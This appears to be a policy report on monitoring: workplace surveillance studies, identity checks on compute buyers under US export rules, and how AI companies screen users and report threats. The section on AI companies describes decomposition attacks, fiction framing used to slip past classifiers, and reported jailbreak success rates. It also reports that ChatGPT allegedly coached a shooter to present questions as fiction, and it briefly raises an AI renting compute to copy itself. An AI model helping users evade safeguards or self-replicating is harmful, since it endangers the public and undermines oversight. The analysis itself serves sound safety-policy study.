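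The truck drivers also behaved worse in an area that the new device did not monitor, but probably to protect their pay rather than because they felt insulted. An employer could address the concern about pay by paying for hours instead of miles, but that would not do much for someone who feels insulted.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 US employees for *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. They found that employees whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. The survey alone is weak evidence that monitoring causes rule-breaking, since employers with unruly staff have more reason to monitor.

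The researchers therefore gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored employees cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring leads people to feel less responsible for their actions and to rely less on their own moral standards.

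Participants cheated less under monitoring if the experimenter treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. A short experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants had no career to lose. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific kind of misconduct, such as theft by restaurant workers, when a response follows quickly.

### A curtain in a factory and badges in hospitals

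Monitoring can also reduce output without making anyone resentful or dishonest. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, built so that managers could see everyone at work. The workers had found quicker ways to do their jobs but went back to the official method when a manager came near, because that was easier than explaining themselves.

Bernstein had curtains put up around some of the production lines, and output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Workers behind a curtain could still see each other, so they could share improvements and try things out. Because the factory went on counting what each line produced, the experiment is evidence against watching how people work but not against measuring their output.

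The official method of hand-washing in hospitals is the best one, but staff often skip it. In their 2017 paper, *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Bradley Staats and colleagues examined a system that used electronic badges and sensors to record whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. They report that compliance rose a lot while the system was running, but fell below its original level when hospitals stopped using it.

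Insured drivers' improvement also seems to have ended when the tracking did. Hospital staff may have come to think of hand-washing as something they did for the system, and so had less reason to do it when nobody was recording. Or the hospitals that gave up the system may have been losing interest in hand hygiene generally. In either case, an employer that introduces monitoring temporarily should not expect good habits to outlast it.

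Siegel and colleagues left hand-hygiene studies out of their 2022 analysis because washing hands is a single, well-defined act, while most jobs have many parts. Their average therefore excludes one of the areas where monitoring seems to work best.

### Which features make a difference

Employers are usually advised to explain the purpose of monitoring, be open about it, give staff a say and use the data to help them improve. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) tested some of this advice in a survey of industrial workers. The researchers collected 391 questionnaires from 29 organisations in Germany and counted how many of 15 monitoring techniques each worker reported.

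The numbers in the table are correlations with monitoring or, in the rows on openness and control, with having more of that feature.

| Feature | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 | German survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Task performance: 0.20 for safety or administration, 0.08 for appraisal, −0.05 for no stated purpose | Performance: −0.04 for maintaining performance, 0.03 for no stated purpose | No reliable effect on the link with stress |
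| Openness | Attitudes: 0.24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Control or a say | Attitudes: 0.24 | Not tested | No reliable effect on the link with stress |
| Feedback | Not tested | Stress: 0.27 with feedback, −0.02 without | Not tested |
| Performance targets | Not tested | Job satisfaction: −0.25 with targets, −0.08 without | Not tested |

Being open about monitoring and giving employees control over it have the most consistent support, but mainly as ways to improve attitudes. Employees who knew more about the monitoring were more satisfied and more committed to their employer, and those with more control over it thought it fairer. Ravid and colleagues found no clear link between openness and performance, and too few studies had looked at stress. An employer that explains its monitoring well can therefore expect fewer complaints, but not necessarily better work or less stressed staff. *Monitoring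 what and how* adds that attitudes are worse when monitoring is unpredictable and aimed at individuals.

Studies conflict on whether the purpose of monitoring changes its effect on performance. In Ravid and colleagues' early analysis, monitoring for safety or administration was associated with better task performance, while monitoring for no stated reason was not. In Siegel and colleagues' 2022 analysis, the differences were small, in the opposite direction, and too uncertain to interpret. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a survey of 223 employees in China, linked better performance to both monitoring meant to develop staff and monitoring meant to prevent problems.

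The German survey gives even less support to the standard advice. Stress was higher in firms where workers reported more monitoring, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale for each additional technique. Workers' views of the monitoring's purpose did not reliably change this relationship. In firms where workers saw the monitoring as good for their development, more monitoring went with lower job satisfaction, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

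Having a say didn't clearly help either. Employees whose supervisors consulted them were more satisfied, but the link between monitoring and stress was no weaker for them. It was also no weaker where there was an influential works council, the elected body that a German employer must involve when it introduces a monitoring system. Laboratory studies had found that a say in monitoring softens its effects, but employees in large firms rarely have as much influence as participants in an experiment.

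Siegel and colleagues suggest that German law may already rule out the kinds of monitoring where purpose matters most. With only 29 firms, the survey could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, there is little evidence that consultation makes heavy monitoring painless.

Feedback seems to involve a trade-off between performance and wellbeing. In the 2022 analysis, monitoring with feedback was associated with much more stress and lower job satisfaction than monitoring without it. Performance was slightly better with feedback (0.05 compared with −0.02), though the difference could be chance. *The Invisible Eye?* describes two field studies in call centres where shorter gaps between assessments were associated with better call quality, which suggests that feedback helps performance. These findings compare different studies or different employees, so something other than feedback may explain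 them. For example, employers may give the most feedback in jobs that are already stressful.

Differences in punishment don't explain why monitoring had good outcomes in some cases and bad ones in others. The students who identified coins worked more accurately only under harsh penalties, but the restaurants cut theft even though managers apparently fired few people. The servers may still have feared being fired, so a visible threat might matter more than how often the employer carries it out.

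The field studies fit better with the idea that the effects of monitoring depend on what people can do instead of the monitored behaviour. Restaurant servers could sell more drinks to make up for the money they no longer stole. Truck drivers could drive faster to make up for lost hours, and the students who resented being checked could be late. In the Chinese factory, workers under observation could please their managers by using a slower method. Monitoring worked best where the alternatives were useful to the employer, or where the monitored act was all the employer wanted, as with hand-washing.

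This explanation comes from a handful of cases, and neither meta-analysis tested it. To apply it, an employer also has to predict how people will adapt. Regulators had years to prepare for electronic logs, but drivers at small trucking companies still found a way to make up the time.

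## Identity checks for buyers of computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of computing power would be mostly limited to who a customer is and how much it uses, whereas insurers and employers monitor how people behave.

Training the most capable AI models takes so many chips that most developers rent them, and most large cloud providers are American. A government that wants to know who might be training a powerful model can therefore ask a fairly small number of companies. Egan and Heim argue that renting chips also gives more control than selling them. A provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, but once a chip leaves the country, nobody can recall it, and the buyer can add it to a larger cluster.

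### What a cloud provider can see

To bill a customer, a provider needs an account name, a means of payment, and a record of which chips the customer rented, how many, and for how long. It also runs the network between the chips, so it can measure how much data passes between them.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can use such information to determine how much compute a job used and roughly what kind of job it was. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data. Answering questions with a finished model takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider can often tell these apart without reading any code or data. It can't tell whether a model is meant for designing medicines or weapons, and a customer could disguise the pattern.

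The amount of compute is easier to establish. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A customer would need at least 28 million H100-hours to reach that threshold, which would cost $56 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Chips in real training runs perform far fewer operations than their maximum, so the bill would probably exceed $100 million. A provider can therefore rule out most of its customers from their invoices alone.

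### From the threshold to a refusal

Egan and Heim's scheme starts with a threshold of this kind. They want the government to revise it regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

If a start-up asks to rent 20,000 H100s for 90 days, it is asking for 43 million chip-hours, or up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The order triggers the checks if the threshold is 10²⁶. The provider then asks about ownership and purpose, looks for signs of fraud, such as forged documents, and records what it finds.

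Next the provider compares the start-up with profiles that the government has labelled high-risk. If the start-up matches one, the provider reports it to the Commerce Department, which could order the provider to turn it away. Egan and Heim also suggest barring companies on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations under export restrictions, from buying compute above the threshold. None of these checks apply to a customer who orders 50 chips.

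*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules. Verification would go further than checking identity. If a customer said it was only running a finished model, but its chip usage looked like training, the provider would have grounds to ask questions.

Buyers can get around the threshold by splitting an order among several providers. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to pool information, and they ask the government to clarify how providers can do so without breaking antitrust law. Buyers can also hide behind a shell company, which exists on paper but does no business. For their 2014 book, *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard it is to get one. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up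 companies. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any. A cloud provider that checks only the name on the account could easily miss the real customer.

Identity checks might also help if an AI system tried to rent compute for itself, for example to run more copies of itself, a possibility Egan and Heim mention. A provider that insists on dealing with a real legal entity would make this harder.

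The biggest gap may be developers that need no provider, such as Google and Meta, which train models in their own data centres. Egan and Heim leave room to extend the scheme to in-house computing, but a company has no reason to check its own identity, so in practice it would have to report to the government instead.

### US rules since 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, said in 2009 that those controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

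In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks similar to the know-your-customer rules for banks. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, collecting names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 but did not finalise the rule before Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement, but the identity checks were based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

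The Biden administration issued two other rules in its last days. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that they were meant to work together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The due diligence rule has survived in amended form. According to the Federal Register (2025), it was designed to get chip factories to vet new customers properly and report more on the riskier ones, so KYC now begins before a chip is made.

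KYC then became a condition for selling chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. BIS used to reject applications to export these chips to China by default. It now reviews each application individually if the exporter certifies, among other things, that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

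This is an indirect form of conditional monitoring, because a Chinese data centre can get the chips only if it agrees to monitor its own customers. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of exporters' certifications, but this may be difficult when the customer records are in China.

Congress has moved more slowly. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the office of its sponsor, Congressman Lawler. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology where that use could seriously threaten national security. The bill reached the Senate the next day. As of June, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page listed no further action. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January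 2027.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026.

Without waiting for either bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on data centres that serve companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any indirect ownership or control from those countries. US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking.

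The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200 chips would reach it. At full capacity, they would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects much smaller customers than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies across linked data centres as well as to single ones. This makes it harder to split an order between sites that one operator runs as a single system, but a customer could still try splitting it among several unconnected operators.

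Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

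The November rule covers chips sent to data centres abroad, so it appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. This is one reason the Remote Access Security Act still matters. None of these measures requires US cloud providers to check their American customers, although Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to support domestic safety rules too.

### What bank checks cost and what they catch

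Nobody can yet say how well know-your-customer (KYC) checks work for compute, but banks have used them for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act dates from 1970, and since 2003 US banks have had to verify the identity of every new customer.

The checks are expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so has some interest in a high estimate, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion a year in 2023. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in a 2020 report on 11 US banks that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but under 1 percent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs on average.

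Despite this spending, authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of what passed through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. The police agency Europol estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the European Union confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol argued in a 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, that the system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what it recovers.

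Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these percentages are rough. But even if the true share were five times Europol's estimate, criminals would still keep about 95 percent.

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because the checks also deter crime and make it less profitable. Suppose a drug dealer with $1,000 in cash has to pay a launderer $100 to get it past the banks, and the police seize $2 of the rest. The system costs him about 10 percent of his income, though seizures account for only 0.2 percent, and some would-be dealers may decide the business isn't worth it. In principle, researchers could judge the system by what launderers charge. In *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004), Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman considered this but found little good data on prices. The US Treasury has since reported that Chinese laundering networks win business partly through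 low fees, which suggests that this deterrent may be getting weaker.

The records also help with investigations. In GAO's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, 72 percent of staff said they had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act to investigate crimes between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, reported in 2018 that at a typical large bank, about 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led law enforcement to follow up with the bank. Both findings can be true because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank that filed a report. Together they suggest that the reports are useful, but that banks file many that nobody needs. US financial institutions filed 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

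### The customers whom banks drop

Honest customers pay for the checks too, and some lose their accounts. Say a money transfer company brings a bank $2,000 a year in profit before the extra checks for its line of business, which cost $5,000. The bank loses money on the account even if it is sure the company is honest. The possibility of a large fine for one bad customer would give the bank another reason to close the account. When banks drop or avoid a whole category of customers instead of assessing each one, they call it de-risking.

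De-risking is common in some places. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks along the US border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers drew extra scrutiny under the anti-money-laundering rules. In a 2017 study by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts.

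Many of these customers still need to move money. In another 2018 report, GAO interviewed 12 companies that send migrants' earnings to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. All 12 had lost some banking relationships in the previous ten years. Some, including all four that served Somalia, had turned to other channels, such as carrying cash. This raised their costs and risks, and left the authorities with less information about the transfers that worried them most.

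### How far the comparison with banks holds for compute

If identity checks apply only above a high threshold, a cloud provider has much less reason to drop honest customers over the cost of checking them. At $2 a chip-hour, the start-up that wanted 20,000 chips would pay about $86 million. The provider could spend $50,000 investigating it, less than 0.1 percent of the bill. Officials could also read every file, because there would be few customers of this size.

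Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. A government can arrange identity checks with a few large firms much more easily than it can supervise thousands of banks. Large providers can also better absorb the fixed costs that burdened the smallest banks GAO examined, although smaller companies that rent out AI chips might struggle.

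These advantages depend on the threshold staying high. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that worry governments. If regulators lower it, the checks also cover universities and small companies, whose accounts are worth less to a provider, and the provider starts to have the same reasons for de-risking as a bank.

Fear of penalties could lead to de-risking even with large customers. An operator in Singapore that can't establish who ultimately owns a customer might refuse anyone with Chinese connections, including companies the November rule doesn't cover. The rule came into force too recently for anyone to know whether this is happening. A regulator could reduce the risk by telling operators exactly which checks are sufficient and giving rejected customers a way to appeal.

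The low recovery rates in banking are weaker evidence against compute KYC than they may seem, because money is easier to split up than a large training run. Criminals can move small sums through many accounts, but the chips in a large run need to exchange data quickly, though researchers have trained some smaller models over ordinary internet connections. However, compute KYC may have to meet a higher standard. A scheme meant to prevent a catastrophe could fail by missing a single customer, while police achieve something modest even if they seize only 1 percent of drug money.

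Banks also watch the criminal money itself, while a compute provider sees only how much processing someone bought, which can be the same for a dangerous model and a harmless one. With identity checks on compute buyers, a government can find out whom to ask about a large training run, and investigators have records if something goes wrong. The checks can't detect someone using a finished model to plan an attack, because that takes very little compute, so AI companies run separate checks on their own users.

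Compute compares worst with banking in international coverage. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and banks almost everywhere want access to US dollars. Compute has no equivalent agreement. The United States has leverage as long as American chips are the best available, but Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own AI chips, and Chinese clouds rent them out.

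Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on cloud access would push China towards its own technology and take business away from US providers. They preferred to let Chinese customers keep renting below a limit while providers monitored them. The November rule still permits rentals below its threshold, and BIS will consider licence applications for larger ones case by case. If BIS rejects most of them, the largest Chinese developers will have more reason to move to domestic clouds, where no US provider can see how much compute they use.

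## How AI companies monitor their users

The company that runs an AI model can see much more of what its users are doing than a cloud provider can, because it processes every prompt and answer. Most of its monitoring looks at these prompts and answers, but it runs some checks before the user types anything.

### Checks before the first prompt

Anthropic allows only adults to use its consumer app. New users confirm that they are at least 18, and software flags conversations in which someone mentions being younger. OpenAI accepts teenagers but gives them a more restricted version of ChatGPT. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day the person is active. If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age with a selfie.

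A rule meant for children can lead a company to check everyone. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would have a similar effect on social media. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that platforms would approve most adults based on their search and posting history, while anyone who might be close to 16 would have to provide photo ID or a face scan.

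AI companies ask more of users who want access to models that could do more damage. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for security specialists, called Trusted Access for Cyber.

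Vetting gives the company information that a prompt often lacks. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may use the same words to ask a model to find the weak points in the same program. If the company knows who is asking, it can help the hospital without helping everyone else.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets these access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. It reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. Governments can also change the criteria suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To avoid compliance problems, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer and restored them on 1 July.

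### Following one request

A user might ask a chatbot to write a convincing email telling staff to reset their passwords. Companies send fake emails like this to train their employees, and thieves send them to steal passwords.

A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, first checks the request. It can stop an openly criminal request before the model answers, but it may miss one that the user has disguised, for example as a scene in a novel. A second classifier checks the answer. It can catch harmful instructions however the user obtained them, and it can detect whether the model refused.

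Both classifiers may miss a plan split across several requests. The same user might next ask for a login page that saves whatever people type, and then for a script that emails a list of addresses. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that a man who set off a bomb in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT which phones don't require personal information for activation. That question looks harmless unless it is read alongside his questions about explosives.

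Researchers call splitting a harmful task into several requests a decomposition attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents, including some that split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. They let each monitor wrongly flag up to 10 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of the split-up tasks, while one that saw the whole conversation caught 96 percent.

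A user can get around that second monitor by spreading the requests over several conversations or accounts. To catch him, the company has to link them, perhaps through a shared payment card or near-identical prompts. Linking also exposes people who keep trying. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that in 2025, attackers given ten tries got past models' safeguards about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent, and most successful attackers would have failed several times first. Detecting coordinated campaigns is still difficult, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it among their research priorities for AI agents.

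Linking requests over days or weeks requires the kind of stored record that some of Anthropic's customers objected to in 2026. Storage also lets investigators search earlier conversations. If they learn in October how a gang disguises its requests, they can look for the same disguise in September's.

Human reviewers can then consider what the user is probably trying to do. They may see from the whole exchange that the person asking for the password email also wrote a training course to go with it. OpenAI sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a "small team trained on our usage policies". Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were angry when they found out.

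If an AI company decides a user has broken its rules, it can warn her, suspend her or close her account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans.

Those figures don't measure how many bans were mistakes. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all bans is probably lower. Overturned bans equal only 0.4 percent of the total, but some wrongly banned people presumably never appealed. The total isn't a count of dangerous people either, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from unsupported countries.

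### Why most flags are wrong

Very few users are dangerous, so even a good monitor will mostly flag harmless people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 of them is dangerous, or 12,000 people in total. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

A monitor that flags 90 percent of dangerous users and 0.1 percent of harmless ones would be 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous user as a harmless one. But if it watched 12,000 dangerous users and about 1.2 billion harmless ones, it would produce 10,800 correct flags and about 1.2 million false ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be right, because harmless users would outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. A flagged user would be about 111 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

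Further checks can remove nearly all the false flags. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads every flagged conversation and keeps 90 percent of the correct flags but only 1 percent of the false ones. Suppose human reviewers then keep 90 percent of the remaining correct flags and 5 percent of the remaining false ones.

| After this stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
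|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 10,800 | 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| Second model | 9,720 | 12,000 | 45% |
| Human review | 8,750 | 600 | 94% |

The second model also makes human review affordable. At five minutes a case, reviewing every flag from the first monitor would take about 2,500 full-time staff, while reviewing only the flags left after the second model would take about 45. But each stage also discards some correct flags, and by the end the company has missed 27 percent of the dangerous users.

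The example optimistically assumes that the two models make different mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a crime novelist's draft. If the second model kept 20 percent of the false flags, only about 4 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also hard to achieve, because it has to cover everything a person writes in a week. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, and each user had 20 conversations a week, it would flag about 2 percent of harmless users that week, or 24 million people.

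Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 10 percent of conversations, 100 times as many as a limit of one in 1,000 would allow. Their harmless conversations were multi-step tasks for AI agents, and ordinary chats may set off fewer false alarms. Even so, a monitor that catches 96 percent of harmful tasks under the 10 percent limit might catch far fewer under a limit practical for a company with a billion users.

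Monitors also often raised flags at the wrong time. In one simulated attack, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 interrupts someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong. Across the split-up tasks, the first flag fell between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the monitor. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early.

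Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. Most of the AI models they used as monitors flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these conversations, even when told to judge the agent's actions. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. That makes sense if the aim is to stop harmful actions, but a company looking for dangerous people might want to know about a request that its model refused.

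The monitor may be less accurate in practice than these results suggest, because a single AI model wrote the agents' side of every conversation and the main tests did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Reporting child abuse material

Most of what a company detects stays inside the company. Child sexual abuse material is an exception. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that US law requires providers to report it as soon as reasonably possible. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The law does not require companies to search for such material, but Anthropic scans what people upload to its own services.

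Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued yet, and 193 concerned other offences and dangers, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic gives no category for the remaining 254.

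Hash matching largely avoids false flags because a harmless file will rarely match a known illegal image. Possessing the image is also a crime, so reviewers don't have to guess what the user plans to do. Monitoring conversations about violence has neither advantage, because many people write about shootings, nearly all of them lawfully, and a reviewer has to predict which of them might act.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

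On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, in June 2025. According to a letter from the company to the Canadian government, described in CP24 (2026), an automated system detected her account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Some of her posts described scenarios of gun violence and alarmed staff, according to the Wall Street Journal.

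The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published her name. An identity check might have connected the two accounts, although she could have borrowed someone else's ID or used another chatbot.

*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the same failure, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

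That month the magazine Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reports that the chatbot had allegedly advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. If so, the company's failure went beyond its decision not to call the police, because its safeguards should have stopped those answers.

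Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police already had some reason for concern. They had once seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back.

### Should companies have to warn the police?

Supporters of a legal duty often start from a Californian case. In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist with good reason to think a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty, according to Fortune (2026). In Lawfare, the law scholar Anat Lior considers how courts might apply it to AI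 companies.

Like the therapist, an AI company may be the only one to hear about a plan. But a therapist knows the client and can ask questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI may know only an account name and some text. Poddar's threat also concerned one woman. Someone who writes about shooting up a school or a shopping mall may not name a victim, so the company would have nobody to warn except the police.

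US law currently lets technology companies choose, in most cases, whether to report a violent user. They generally may not reveal users' conversations to third parties, as The Star notes, but an exception lets them alert the authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life. *Closing the Reporting Gap* objects that this leaves the public dependent on each company's whims, and proposes the child abuse rules as a model.

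David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, also argues that companies should not set their own thresholds for reporting users to the police, and wants a national minimum. OpenAI's statements give him some support. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI's old test for reporting was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, the company promised stronger procedures for contacting the police about "an imminent and credible risk". The wording hardly changed, but OpenAI says it would now report the account it banned in 2025. Outsiders evidently can't tell from the published test which cases the company will report.

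A legal duty would have the same problem. If Canada had written OpenAI's old test into law, reviewers could have reached the same decision in June 2025, since the shooting was eight months away and they saw no sign of imminent planning. A law that clearly covered Van Rootselaar's account would need a lower threshold and would therefore produce more false reports.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, opposes a reporting duty partly for this reason. Police would have to gather the context needed to separate real threats from false ones, and they already struggle with the volume of digital evidence. In the illustration above, a company that reported every flag left by the second model would send the police the names of more than 21,000 people a week, over half of them harmless. Penalties for missed reports would encourage companies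 to over-report, much as US banks file many suspicious activity reports that nobody follows up.

False reports can hurt people. OpenAI says it avoids over-reporting partly because a police visit can be distressing. CIGI adds that people increasingly use chatbots to work through difficult emotions, and may stop if they think anything they say could reach the police. A conversation might have calmed some of them down.

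In the United States, a law requiring companies to monitor users could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. LawAI notes that users may reasonably expect to use AI tools without government surveillance. A company acts more like a government agent when it searches conversations because the law requires it to than when it does so under its own terms. LawAI still thinks carefully designed rules could be permissible, and cites the laws on bank secrecy and child abuse material as precedents.

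Some proposals would give companies a partial duty. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes that companies refer credible, specific and imminent threats after human review, and use their own judgement in less certain cases. Companies would have no general duty to monitor, but they would have to publish a policy on violent users and follow it. 988 is the US crisis line, which could help some people better than the police could. Others have suggested that companies report to an independent safety commission instead of directly to the police.

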